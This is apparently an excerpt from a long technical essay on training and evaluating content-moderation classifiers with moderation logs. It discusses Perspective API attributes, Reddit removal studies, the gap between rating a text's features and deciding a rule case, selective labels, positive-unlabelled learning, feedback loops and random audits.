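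The documentation for *perspective package*, which queries the service from the statistics language R, lists these attributes. Some are close to toxicity, such as attacks on an article's author, attacks on other commenters, obscenity and inflammatory remarks. Others cover spam, incoherent comments and "unsubstantial" ones, meaning trivial or short. LIKELY_TO_REJECT estimates the overall likelihood that the Times's moderators would reject a comment.

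An inoffensive comment such as "Nice photo" under a long investigation might well score high on UNSUBSTANTIAL, and perhaps on LIKELY_TO_REJECT, because the Times was choosing comments it thought worth reading. A developer who treated LIKELY_TO_REJECT as a more refined measure of abuse would probably penalise dull writing too. These attributes will disappear with the rest of Perspective API.

### Removed comments on Reddit

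Moderation standards on Reddit vary by community, or subreddit. According to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q4 2023)*, the company has a sitewide policy, and the users who run each subreddit also set and enforce their own rules.

Removed posts are hard for outsiders to collect. Reddit's API doesn't supply them, so for *LLM-Mod* (2024), a test of GPT-3.5 as a moderator, researchers had to write or generate 108 of the 144 rule-breaking posts. For *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023), Ye, Sikka and colleagues copied comments as users posted them and checked later which ones moderators had removed. In three weeks they collected 1.8 million comments from 56 subreddits in English, German, Spanish and French. Moderators had removed about 1.8% of them, with rates ranging from zero in some subreddits to almost 22% in one.

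An earlier study by Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2018) compared removals across 100 English-language subreddits. As Ye and colleagues describe it, the study trained a separate classifier for each subreddit on removed and remaining comments, then used clustering to find the norms the subreddits shared. Nearly all of them removed hate speech and personal attacks. Other norms, such as not replying with memes, applied in groups of subreddits, and some, such as not offering commerce tips, applied in only one.

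Ye and colleagues trained a single classifier on the English removals from 48 subreddits. It used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and reached an AUC of 67.4 on new English comments. It did as well or better on machine-translated German and French comments, with AUCs of 71.2 and 71.6, so at least some of what it learned was not specific to English-speaking moderators.

The researchers also tried training on small groups of similar subreddits. For a model based on multilingual BERT, adding comments from the Islam subreddit to those from the Judaism subreddit raised the AUC from 62.1 to 68.3, and adding the Christianity subreddit brought no further gain. But the results were unstable. When the researchers added comments about anime in general to those about the series Naruto, another model's AUC fell from 64.5 to 31.1, well below the 50 expected from guessing.

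### What offensive-language models miss

Ye and colleagues tested whether data on offensive language is enough to predict removals, using three models trained on tweets annotated for hate speech or offensive language. One of them reached an AUC of 61.1 on the English Reddit removals, compared with 67.4 for the model trained on removals.

The researchers also took a random sample of 1,000 removed comments and recorded which ones each approach flagged, using the average score of the three offensive-language models. Their percentages work out as follows:

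| | Removal model flags | Removal model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive-language models flag | 147 | 37 |
| Offensive-language models miss | 339 | 477 |

The offensive-language models caught 184 of the removals, and the model trained on removals caught 486. These counts alone don't prove that the second approach is better, because a model can catch more removals just by flagging more comments. Measured by AUC, which doesn't depend on the flagging threshold, the model trained on removals is still better, but only modestly. Almost half of the removed comments were caught by neither approach.

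The missed comments show why. One told a Minecraft player to contact an account on Instagram for help. Its average offensiveness score was 0.01, and moderators probably removed it as self-promotion. Another expressed disappointment with a Halo games console in the subreddit for Halo fans. A third, which neither approach flagged, just asked whether a cat had written something. Ye and colleagues had to guess why moderators removed these comments, because their data included the removals but not the rules behind them.

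Human annotators came to a similar result. In a sample of 1,238 comments across the four languages, they judged 28% of the removed comments offensive, but also 20% of those that stayed up. If these shares hold for the English data, where moderators removed just under 2% of comments, then out of every 1,000 comments moderators would remove about 19, including about 5 offensive ones, and leave up about 195 offensive ones. A perfect detector of offensive language would then flag about 200 comments but find only about 5 of the 19 removals. Samory (2021), as summarised by Ye and colleagues, found that comments moderators had explicitly approved were often as toxic and insulting as removed ones.

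*Toxicity Detection is NOT all you Need* (Cao, Domingo and colleagues, 2023) examined 41 rules from three subreddits about atheism, films and history. Simple pattern-matching could enforce four of them, and only seven of the other 37 concerned toxicity. The rest included bans on low-effort posts, proselytizing and homework questions. Moderators may use one rule a hundred times as often as another, so the share of rules about toxicity can differ greatly from the share of removals. At 24sata, the single rule on abuse accounted for 38% of blocked comments.

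Toxicity models may not fit even rules about toxicity. The atheism subreddit bans harassment but allows swearing, so Cao and colleagues concluded that a standard toxicity model would need changes before moderators could use it there.

Other rules depend on facts outside the text. Users may give medical advice in r/askdocs but not in r/bodyweightfitness, and r/science requires research to be less than six months old. Giving a language model the written rules only partly solves this problem. In the *LLM-Mod* tests, GPT-3.5 had the rules but caught only 43% of rule-breaking posts. Newer models would probably do better. But one subreddit in the tests discouraged questions that people had asked often recently, and no model can apply that rule without seeing the recent questions.

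Recording the reason for each removal would help a classifier with some of these cases. Ye and colleagues asked annotators to identify the rule broken by each of 145 comments removed from a subreddit about stocks. They kept the 111 comments on which the annotators largely agreed. Of these, 54 lacked context, 36 were uncivil and 21 were spam or self-promotion. A simple classifier told the three groups apart with an AUC of 91.8. This is easier than predicting removals, because every comment in the test had already broken a rule, but the result suggests that a model can learn the separate reasons more easily than a label that combines them.

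### What companies have disclosed

Companies disclose much less about the classifiers they run than the news-site and Reddit studies do about their data, which they describe in detail. In March 2024, Android Authority's *Reddit will now use an AI model to fight harassment (APK teardown)* quoted Reddit's description of a new harassment filter. Reddit said it had trained the filter's language model on moderators' actions and on content removed by its internal tools and enforcement teams. The article left open how well the filter would work.

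This description covers labels from several sources. The company's enforcement teams apply its sitewide policy, while volunteer moderators also apply their own subreddits' rules. If Reddit included every moderator removal, the filter was also trained on removals for self-promotion and outdated research. If Reddit included only removals for harassment, the filter's quality depends on how accurately moderators recorded their reasons, and 24sata's moderators often changed theirs when they reviewed the same content again.

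Reddit's description, together with Meta's statement that it trains on every decision its reviewers make, is direct evidence that large platforms reuse their enforcement logs. How they turn particular decisions into labels mostly has to be inferred.

There is less evidence that classifiers trained on such logs are then used to judge text written by an AI. Reddit has built a similar service, but it screens a language model's input rather than its output. *How Reddit built a LLM guardrails platform* (Akiri and Raithel) describes how the service checks for harassment, violence and attempts to manipulate the model, and blocks such text before it reaches the model. The reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.97. Reddit's removals would be an obvious source of labels for the service, though that is a guess.

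garak, a tool for testing language models, does score their replies. One of its tests sends each reply to Perspective and checks the score for identity attacks, an attribute that Jigsaw trained on annotators' ratings. A tester could request LIKELY_TO_REJECT from the same service with very little extra work, and would then be grading a chatbot on whether the New York Times would publish its replies as reader comments. Companies that run both a social platform and a chatbot have the logs, the classifiers and the AI output in one place. It would be surprising if none of them had used a classifier trained on removals to score their chatbot's replies, but this remains an inference.

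## Rating a text and deciding a case are different judgements

Perspective's raters and Gazzetta's moderators both gave yes-or-no answers about comments, but to different questions. A rater decides whether a comment has some feature, such as rudeness, while a moderator decides whether it breaks the site's rules and often also what should happen to the person who wrote it. Anyone who assumes that a label measures whether text is unacceptable is treating these answers as interchangeable.

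### A quoted slur

Suppose Dana posts in a public thread on a football forum that Marek insulted her last night. She quotes his message in full, including the slur, and asks a moderator to act. The forum bans attacks on other members and requires complaints about members to go to the moderators privately. A sensible moderator would remove her comment from the thread, write to her, and suspend Marek.

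| Question | Answer | Label for Dana's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the comment contain a slur? | Yes | 1 |
| Does it break the rule against attacks? | No | 0 |
| Does it break the rule about complaints? | Yes | 1 |
| Should the forum sanction Dana? | No | 0 |

All four answers are correct. An engineer who labels every removed comment as violating would teach the classifier that Dana's request for help is a violation. Labelling by sanctions gives a better result for Dana, but the label on Marek's message may then depend on his past behaviour as well as his words.

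Wulczyn and colleagues apparently counted a quoted attack as an attack in the Wikipedia ratings, so Dana's complaint could get almost the same label as the message she complained about.

### When the rule is only a list of features

The answers differ in Dana's case because the rule against attacks requires more than a slur. If a rule simply bans certain features, asking whether a text has those features should give the same result as asking whether it breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms*.

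The researchers invented four codes for dress, school meals, dogs in a building, and comments in an online forum. Each code listed three features, and anything with at least one of them broke the code. The forum's code banned threats, obscene language, and negative remarks about race, religion or other sensitive characteristics. For each code, they picked 2,000 photos or comments that arguably had at least one of the features. The comments came from the Civil Comments data.

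One group of crowdworkers said whether each feature was present in an item, without seeing the code. The researchers then applied the code, counting a yes to any feature as a violation. A second group read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified their decision. Twenty people from each group judged every item.

The first method produced more violations under all four codes, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 points for clothing and comments.

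Combining three answers could create a gap like this by itself. If a careless rater wrongly says yes to 5% of features, about 14% of harmless items are counted as violations. But the gap also appears in the separate answers. For 11 of the 12 features, people judging violations were less likely to say the feature was present.

Comments showed one of the weakest effects. In separate tests of each item, the two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. A test at the usual 5% level can flag up to 5% of items by chance, so this result alone isn't evidence that the method changed the verdict on any particular comment. The shift in the average across all 2,000 comments is better evidence of an effect, because it is very unlikely to be chance, though it is small.

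Balagopalan and colleagues also checked whether the first group lacked context. They told a third group that it was identifying features to assess whether a comment was "respectful", and the share of comments with a significant difference rose to about 10%. Neither changing the order of the questions nor asking about compliance instead of violation made a significant difference.

The researchers suggest, as one interpretation, that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. A dog's owner could lose a flat if someone wrongly finds a violation, whereas wrongly calling the dog large is only a bad description. Such care is a little surprising, because the codes were invented and affected nobody. Moderators might be even more lenient because their decisions do affect people, or less lenient because of long practice. The experiment can't settle this because all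 its participants were crowdworkers.

### What the gap does to a trained model

To measure the effect on classifiers, the researchers trained models on each type of label and tested them against the second group's decisions about violations. Under all four codes, the models trained on feature labels were less accurate and produced more false positives.

The model used for comments was ALBERT, a small language model. Training it on decisions about whether comments broke a rule, instead of labels of their features, improved its accuracy by 5.5%. Keeping the feature labels and switching to BERT, a larger model, improved accuracy by only 2.1%. Across the experiments, using the wrong type of label hurt performance about as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise or discarding at least half the data. However, the results for comments varied a lot between training runs, and for some models the difference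 was not statistically significant in a paired test.

In a preliminary analysis of comments that mention men or women, the model trained on features predicted violations 13 to 15 percentage points more often than the other model, while the gap between the labels for comments in general was under 8 points. The gap between the models may be larger because a model that has to answer yes or no can turn a small difference in raters' votes into opposite verdicts on many close cases.

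Balagopalan and colleagues cite Perspective as an example of using feature labels to enforce rules. On their evidence, a forum that deletes whatever Perspective scores as toxic will probably delete more than people applying the forum's own rule would. Longer instructions for raters may not fix this. An earlier study by Röttger and colleagues compared raters who gave their own view of what is hateful with raters who followed a detailed definition. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that both groups were still judging whether a text had a feature, not whether it broke a policy.

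The difference between rating a text and deciding a case is a good reason to train on moderation decisions, since a moderator does at least decide whether a rule was broken. Balagopalan and colleagues would rather have developers collect new decisions under conditions designed to limit bias than copy historical ones, although they admit that this costs much more. If moderators are lenient because they don't want to wrong an author, it isn't obvious that a filter for chatbot replies should learn the same leniency.

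### Wikipedia's ratings and sanctions

With Wikipedia's records, researchers can compare what crowdworkers think of a comment with what administrators did to its author. Wulczyn and colleagues used their classifier in place of crowdworkers to find attacks among the comments from 2015, then checked whether the author received a warning or a block within seven days. A warning followed 7.7% of the flagged comments, a block followed 7.0%, and at least one of the two followed 11.3%.

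With a precision of 0.63, about 6,300 of every 10,000 flagged comments were attacks, and sanctions followed 1,130 of the 10,000. Dividing 1,130 by 6,300 gives the estimate that 17.9% of attacks led to a warning or block, which assumes that all 1,130 sanctions followed real attacks. If the 3,700 false alarms were just as likely to lead to a sanction, the rate for real attacks would be 11.3%. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, since someone who writes a furious comment that stops just short of an attack may well be about to get blocked.

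Suppose an engineer used these sanctions as labels, with 1 for a comment followed by a warning or block and 0 for any other. Even at the higher rate, about 5,170 of the 6,300 attacks would get a 0. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to give a typical attack a score of about 0.18, the share of attacks labeled 1, so it would flag almost nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

Lowering the threshold would largely solve the problem if administrators had chosen at random which attacks to punish, because attacks would still score higher than harmless comments. But administrators were more likely to block repeat offenders, so the classifier would also learn those users' favourite topics and phrases, and would tend to give lower scores to attacks by occasional offenders.

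The 17.9% figure is an imperfect estimate of the recall of Wikipedia's sanctions, meaning the share of attacks they catch. The 16.9% of comments near blocks that were attacks is also an imperfect estimate of the sanctions' precision.

The seven-day window can count one block several times, once for each attack that came before it, and can count a block that the user received for something else. It misses a warning given on the eighth day and any case where someone deleted the comment but took no action against its author. It also covers only the attacks that the classifier found, and the classifier misses 37% of them.

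The other figure is even less like precision, because only one of the five comments sampled around each block may have led to the block. If every block were justified by exactly one attack among its five comments, attacks would make up 20% of the comments. If each justified block came with one attack and the other blocks with none, a share of 16.9% would mean that about 85% of the blocks were justified. The error rate would be 83% only if an engineer labelled all five comments as violations.

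Both figures also depend on the assumption that the crowd's view of a text determines what administrators should have done. An administrator may agree that a comment was insulting and still decide that a usually patient editor deserves no sanction for it. Labelling the comment "not insulting" because there was no sanction would then be wrong, even though the administrator made no mistake.

### German comments judged twice

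*RP-Mod & RP-Crowd* (Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues, 2021) offers a more direct comparison. The dataset contains 85,000 reader comments from the Rheinische Post, a large German newspaper, each with a moderator's decision and five crowdworkers' votes. The newspaper's moderators check every comment before it appears. The sample includes 7,141 comments they rejected and a random selection of those they accepted.

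The crowdworkers decided whether each comment was fit to publish. If they thought it wasn't, they had to give at least one reason from a list: sexism, racism, threats, insults, profanity, advertising, or organisational remarks such as asking why a comment had been blocked. The moderators had helped settle this list in a workshop, so the crowdworkers were answering a question close to the one moderators answer.

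The researchers' counts can be broken down by the number of crowdworkers who voted to reject a comment:

| Crowd votes to reject | Comments | Rejected by moderators | Share rejected by moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56,167 | 2,507 | 4% |
| 1 | 17,640 | 1,826 | 10% |
| 2 | 6,677 | 1,292 | 19% |
| 3 | 2,888 | 830 | 29% |
| 4 | 1,209 | 475 | 39% |
| 5 | 419 | 211 | 50% |

The moderators were more likely to reject a comment when more crowdworkers objected to it, but they accepted half of the comments that all five crowdworkers would have rejected. The real share was probably higher, because the sample leaves out many accepted comments. More than a third of the comments the moderators rejected drew no objection from the crowdworkers.

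Whether the crowd or the moderators look stricter depends on how many votes it takes to reject a comment. If two votes are enough, the crowd rejects 11,193 comments, far more than the moderators did. If it takes a majority of three, the crowd rejects only 4,516.

Under the majority rule, the crowd and the moderators agree on 90% of the comments, but they would agree on 87% by chance because both accept most comments. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does, is about 0.21.

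The crowdworkers didn't agree much with each other. Their alpha was 0.19, compared with 0.45 for the Wikipedia ratings. The moderators' decisions have a correlation of about 0.27 with the number of crowd votes in the table. With an alpha of 0.19, we would expect even a sixth crowdworker's decisions to have a correlation of only about 0.32 with the votes of the other five. Much of the moderators' disagreement with the crowd may therefore be the same kind that exists within the crowd, rather than the result of a different standard.

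Assenmacher and colleagues also trained classifiers on both types of label. Their best model, a German version of BERT, reached an AUC of 0.914 when they trained and tested it on the crowd's majority labels, and 0.791 when they used the moderators' decisions. They caution that the two scores aren't directly comparable and don't show that the moderators made more mistakes. Comments that three people object to may be more obvious cases. Moderators also often know which accounts to watch, and that information isn't in the text of a comment.

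### Ignorance of the rules

Someone who trusts moderation records could reply that the crowdworkers are wrong because they don't know the rules. A crowdworker who rejects every comment with a swear word would be mistaken on the atheism subreddit, which allows swearing. The German crowdworkers had a short briefing and a test of 20 comments that earlier raters had labelled unanimously. Passing it showed that they could recognise easy cases, but not that they knew how the newspaper handled difficult ones. If they disagreed with the moderators because they didn't know the rules, that is a reason to prefer the moderators' labels.

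*Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for this. It reports a survey of 798 users of a subreddit devoted to debate. Users' support was high for the rules but low for how moderators applied them. Depending on the rule, the correlation between users' opinions and moderators' decisions ranged from 0.14 to 0.45. The correlations were only slightly higher when users were asked to predict what the moderators would do. If users had understood the moderators' standard and merely disliked it, they should have predicted the decisions much better.

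So these users didn't know how moderators applied the rules, even though they belonged to the community and mostly approved of the rules. But this also makes the moderators' decisions less attractive as labels. If regular users can't predict the decisions, a classifier trained on them learns the moderators' unwritten habits as well as the written rules, and those habits may not suit text from elsewhere.

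Better training for raters would help separate ignorance of the rules from real disagreement. *Venire* taught crowdworkers a single r/ChangeMyView rule, which bans rudeness or hostility towards other users. The crowdworkers answered practice questions that showed the moderators' actual decisions with short explanations, then judged comments from the subreddit's moderation log. Any disagreement that remains after such practice is harder to attribute to ignorance.

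Moderators know the rules but still disagree with each other. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million entries from five years of moderation logs in 24 subreddits and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Many of these disputes concerned behaviour where the user's intent was hard to judge, such as trolling or brigading, in which a group of outsiders floods a discussion. The undisputed cases weren't necessarily clear, since a second moderator may never have looked at some of them.

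Ignorance therefore can't explain all the disagreement, but the German data can't show how much of it is due to the moderators. Each comment has votes from five crowdworkers but a decision from only one moderator, so nobody knows how often a second moderator at the Rheinische Post would have agreed with the crowd.

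## Why unreviewed content is not the same as acceptable content

The Rheinische Post's moderators read every comment before it appears, so somebody has accepted each comment on the newspaper's site. Large platforms publish posts first and review very few of them. If an engineer at such a platform labels every post acceptable unless moderators removed it, the posts with that label will include both those that a reviewer decided to leave up and those that nobody reviewed.

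On Reddit, the log shows that a volunteer moderator judged a comment acceptable only if the moderator approved it. A moderator who reads a comment and scrolls on leaves no entry, so the comment counts as never reviewed even though someone read it.

### A platform with 100,000 posts

Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts, of which 2,000 break its rules, and its reviewers make no mistakes. They review 3,000 posts, remove the 1,200 that break the rules and approve the other 1,800.

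| | Violating | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Approved | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Never reviewed | 800 | 96,200 | 97,000 |

The platform removed 1,200 violating posts and left 800 more up, so its true recall is 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%. Counting every post that stayed up as acceptable would leave out those 800 violations and put recall at 100%.

The 800 wrong labels make up less than 1% of the posts labelled 0, but they cover 40% of all the violations. They also make tests against the log misleading. Suppose the engineer tests two classifiers this way. One flags exactly the 1,200 posts that reviewers removed and gets perfect precision and recall. The other flags exactly the 2,000 violations, but 800 of its correct flags count as errors, so its precision appears to be 60% and the engineer would choose the first classifier, even though it is worse.

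The approvals have correct labels but will have almost no influence on the classifier. Most are hard cases, since reviewers usually saw them because of a report or a borderline score, and they could teach a classifier where the rule stops applying. But they make up only 1.8% of the 98,800 posts that reviewers didn't remove. If the engineer draws 1,200 of those posts at random to balance the 1,200 removals, about 22 will be approvals, and the classifier will mostly learn to tell violations from obviously harmless posts such as birthday greetings.

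Real platforms may miss far more than this invented one. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, estimated how many comments in 97 popular subreddits broke any of eight widely shared norms, such as those against bigotry and personal attacks. Among comments still online, 6.25% of those from 2016–17 and 4.28% of those from December 2020 broke at least one norm. Moderators had removed only 4.86% of the violating comments in the first period and 10.54% in the second. They may have left some of the others up deliberately, because certain subreddits allow vulgar comments and the comments still online include any that moderators had approved.

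### Selective labels

Labels that exist only for items an earlier process chose are called selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases him. Released defendants aren't a random sample, so a model's accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on defendants kept in jail.

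D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty at a company that made very small loans. When a model rejected a loan that the loan officers had approved, he could check its decision against whether the borrower had repaid, but when it approved a loan they had refused, there was no repayment record to check.

An engineer can't determine a new classifier's precision from a platform's moderation log if the classifier flags posts that nobody reviewed. Suppose it flags 2,500 of 100,000 posts, and reviewers had removed 1,000 of those, approved 300 and never seen the other 1,200. Its precision could be anywhere from 40%, if all 1,200 unreviewed posts are harmless, to 88%, if they all break the rules.

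Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, gets around the problem by using differences between judges. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, since their outcomes are on record. The model picks the riskiest of them to detain until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. Researchers then compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear with how many of those the stricter judge released did. This requires the judges to have had similar cases, as they would if the court assigned cases at random. A platform could copy the method by randomly assigning posts to two systems, one of which sends many more posts to review. Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose work D'Amour explains, also combine records from two decision systems, and they get a narrower range for a new model's performance, though not a single figure.

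Missing labels are easier to fill in for moderation than for bail or lending. The platform still has the unreviewed post and can have it reviewed later, whereas nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Moderation labels are missing mainly because reviews cost money.

It can also be reasonable to treat some of the missing labels as known. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) studies a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. It aims to predict whether the authorities will later place a child outside the home, but the data contains that outcome only for investigated calls. The paper first trains a model to predict the staff's decisions. Where the model gives a call less than a 5% chance of investigation, the paper uses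 the staff's judgement that the child is at low risk as the label, because experienced people who nearly always dismiss a certain kind of call are probably right.

An engineer could likewise label posts acceptable if they have almost no chance of review. But this is weaker evidence, because the hotline's staff had considered every call, whereas no human has seen most never-reviewed posts. A program consistently did not select them for review. The evidence is weaker still if the engineer is trying to replace that program because it misses too much.

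De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that the usual tests can miss the problem. In an experiment with partly simulated labels, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the calls that staff confidently dismissed, but its results on the investigated calls did not reveal this.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

The engineer could instead treat never-reviewed posts as unlabelled. Learning from positive and unlabelled examples, or PU learning, covers data in which some positives (here, violations) have labels and everything else could be either positive or negative. In their survey of the field, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) call treating every unlabelled example as negative the simplest and most naive assumption. They observe that it obviously doesn't hold, but that people often make it because it lets them use standard software.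 An engineer who treats everything a platform left up as acceptable is making this assumption.

Let *y* be 1 if a post violates the rules, and *s* be 1 if the post is labeled a violation in the log. The propensity score *e*(*x*) = Pr(*s* = 1 | *y* = 1, *x*) is the chance that a violating post with features *x* gets that label. Its average over all violating posts is the label frequency *c*, which is 0.6 on the invented platform.

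The most convenient assumption is that violations are "selected completely at random", so that *e*(*x*) equals *c* for every violating post. Then

Pr(*s* = 1 | *x*) = *c* · Pr(*y* = 1 | *x*)

A classifier trained on these labels gives scores that are too low but still rank the posts correctly. Dividing each score by *c* corrects it, so when *c* is 0.6, a score of 0.45 becomes 0.75.

The log doesn't show *c*, the share of violations that moderators caught. A log of 1,200 removals could mean that they caught 60% of 2,000 violations or 10% of 12,000. Estimating *c* requires a further assumption, such as that posts with a certain feature always break the rules. The share of those posts that moderators removed is then an estimate of *c*. If the removed posts are a fair sample of all violations, the engineer can estimate a new classifier's recall without knowing *c*, but needs *c* to estimate its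 precision.

Reddit's moderators remove some kinds of violations much more often than others. Park and colleagues estimate that in the 2016–17 data, moderators removed about 35% of comments with pornographic links but only 4% of comments with misogynistic or vulgar slurs.

A weaker assumption, called "selected at random", lets the chance of a label vary with a post's recorded features. Suppose the 2,000 violations on the invented platform are 1,000 open insults, of which reviewers remove 90%, and 1,000 veiled threats, of which they remove 30%. The total is still 1,200 removals. Dividing every score by 0.6 would change an obvious insult's score from 0.9 to 1.5, which isn't a probability, and an equally certain threat's score from 0.3 to 0.5. An engineer who knows the two removal rates can instead count each removed insult as 1/0.9 insults and each removed threat as 1/0.3 threats, which restores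 the 1,000 of each. In tests reported in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), this kind of weighting predicted better than assuming a constant rate when labelling was uneven.

Even this weaker assumption fails if the chance of a label depends on something outside the data, as *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) points out. For example, whether anyone reviews a post can depend on a bystander's report, which text-only training data don't include.

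PU learning also treats every labelled violation as real, although 24sata's moderators cleared about half of their disputed blocks on a second look. In its basic form, it can't use known negatives, so it treats the 1,800 approvals as unlabelled. Some methods then train on "reliable negatives", the unlabelled examples least like the known positives. If approved posts tend to look like removed ones, these methods will leave the approvals out of that set.

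### What Reddit's moderators approve

Researchers rarely get to study approvals, because an approved comment looks like any other comment that is still online. *On Positive Moderation Decisions* (Samory, 2021) studies approvals in subreddits whose moderators let a bot publish their logs. The data cover more than two years, and Samory kept 49 English-language subreddits that each had at least 100 approved and 100 removed comments.

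Many of the approved comments came from heated arguments. Samory grouped the comments by topic and found sarcasm, swearing, quarrels about what somebody had meant, disputes over race, gender and politics, and complaints about the moderators themselves.

Samory then compared approved, removed and never-reviewed comments from the same subreddits. Approved comments generally fell between the other two groups, but closer to the removed ones, in toxicity (measured with Perspective), swearing, sexual words, anger and the use of "you". They also had more complicated prose and more favourable votes from other users than either group. Comparing the comments' meanings using sentence embeddings showed no consistent pattern across subreddits. Approved comments therefore seem to resemble removed ones more in tone than in content.

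To see how much this matters for a classifier, Samory trained two logistic regressions on the words in each subreddit's comments. The first distinguished removed comments from never-reviewed ones, the comparison researchers usually make because they lack data on approvals, and the second distinguished removed comments from approved ones. Every test had equal numbers of each kind, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives medians across subreddits.

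| Training data | Accuracy, removed or never reviewed | Accuracy, removed or approved |
|---|---|---|
| Removed and never-reviewed comments | 74% | 58% |
| Removed and approved comments | 60% | 66% |

A developer who used never-reviewed comments for both training and testing would report 74%. The same classifier scored 58% on the decisions that moderators faced. About half of the drop comes from the harder task, since a classifier trained on approved comments scored 66% on it. The other half comes from training on never-reviewed comments instead of approved ones.

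The classifier trained on never-reviewed comments labelled only 46% of approved comments as acceptable, so it would have removed more than half of what moderators had chosen to keep. Its overall accuracy was 58%, which is better than guessing, so it must have flagged roughly 70% of the removed comments. It had learned to flag heated language, which is common in both approved and removed comments.

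Samory's error analysis supports this explanation only weakly. The classifier wrongly flagged approved comments more often when they were toxic or contained swearing or sexual words, and less often when they had elaborate prose or good votes. But all the features together accounted for little of the variation in which comments it got wrong.

Most researchers can't get data on which comments moderators approved, so Samory tried five rules for choosing never-reviewed comments as substitutes. Samory trained classifiers on these substitutes, then tested the classifiers on moderators' real decisions to approve or remove comments.

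| Never-reviewed comments used | Accuracy | Approved comments recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, for comparison | 58% | 46% |
| Lowest user votes | 59% | 54% |
| Most similar in meaning to removed comments | 59% | 53% |
| Highest user votes | Similar to lowest votes | Fewer than with lowest votes |
| Authors with earlier removals | Below random choice | No figure in the text |
| Most toxic | Worst of the five | No figure in the text |

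The two best rules helped the classifier recognise more approved comments but raised its accuracy by only one point, while real approvals raised it by eight. The most toxic comments probably did worst because many were violations that no moderator had seen. An engineer looking for hard examples of acceptable speech will also find missed violations, and needs a moderator's decision to tell the two apart.

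These results come from simple models that weigh words without using context, and a modern language model might do much better on the hard cases. Moderators who publish their logs may also be unusually tolerant of angry arguments. Samory left out comments shorter than 50 characters and those with conflicting decisions, such as a removal followed by an approval. The conflicting cases were probably among the hardest, so including them might have lowered the scores further.

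### The feedback loop

Missing labels do more harm when a platform keeps retraining its classifier. The classifier learns from reviewers' decisions but, as Lykouris and Weng point out, it also determines which posts reviewers see, so each version affects the training data for the next.

Suppose a new insult appears in 100 posts, half of which are attacks. The classifier wasn't trained on the word and scores every post at 0.3. Posts need a score of at least 0.5 to be sent for review, so it sends none of them. Users report five of the attacks, and reviewers remove them. If the engineer labels everything else as acceptable, the new training data contain five posts labeled as violations and 95 labeled as acceptable. The next version learns to score such posts at about 0.05 instead of the correct 0.5, and is even less likely to send them for review.

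If the first version had scored the posts at 0.7, they would have gone to reviewers, who would have removed the attacks and approved the rest. Training the next version on both kinds of decision could then have corrected the error, as long as the platform had stored the approvals. A score above the upper threshold also causes errors, because the software deletes harmless posts without review and only an appeal can reveal the mistake.

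Lykouris and Weng show that a common way of choosing posts for review counts only the benefit of getting the current post right, and ignores how its label could improve the classifier's decisions on later ones. Their algorithm adds a priority queue for posts whose labels would be especially useful, limited to one post at a time so that it doesn't use up the reviewers' capacity. A post joins the queue if the classifier is so uncertain about posts of its type that it could make serious mistakes on them. In simulations, this algorithm worked better than the simpler approach.

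The algorithm measures uncertainty using only reviewed posts. If the engineer had counted the 95 unremoved posts with the new insult as known acceptable examples, the algorithm would have measured low uncertainty for posts containing the word and added none of them to the queue.

### Random audits

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers judge a random sample of never-reviewed posts. This needs no assumption about why the original process skipped them, but it takes a lot of work because violations are rare.

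On the invented platform, reviewing a 1% sample of the never-reviewed posts means 970 extra reviews, about a third of the reviewers' existing work. The sample should contain about eight violations, which suggests that about 800 are still up. But it could easily contain three or 13 by chance, so the 95% range for the platform's recall is about 47% to 83%. A 10% sample narrows the range to 55–65% but requires 9,700 reviews, more than three times the existing work.

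The auditors also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly call just 1% of harmless posts violations, they will add about ten false violations to the eight real ones in the smaller sample. The platform would then estimate its recall at about 40% instead of 60%. A second review of each apparent violation would catch most of these errors with little extra work, since there are few to check.

OpenAI had the same problem as Wulczyn and colleagues, because random samples contain too few violations to train on. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe a classifier for monitoring the inputs and outputs of language models. They chose some text for labelling at random, some because it had a high score, and some because its score was close to 0.5. They kept the random samples so that some of the data would reflect ordinary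 traffic.

In an experiment, only 3.4% of randomly chosen texts were undesirable in any way, compared with about 40% of those that the combined method selected. Hateful content with threats or calls for violence made up 0.03% of the random texts and 0.67% of the selected ones. At those rates, finding 100 examples would require labeling about 330,000 random texts or 15,000 selected ones. Training on the selected texts also improved the classifier more in every category than training on the random ones.

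An audit of a classifier has to include posts that the classifier didn't flag. *QUEST* (2021), which simulates review queues, describes checking classifiers by sending reviewers a sample of the content that the classifiers flag as suspicious. Such a check can reveal false alarms, but it can't find violations the classifier missed.

### Weighting by the chance of review

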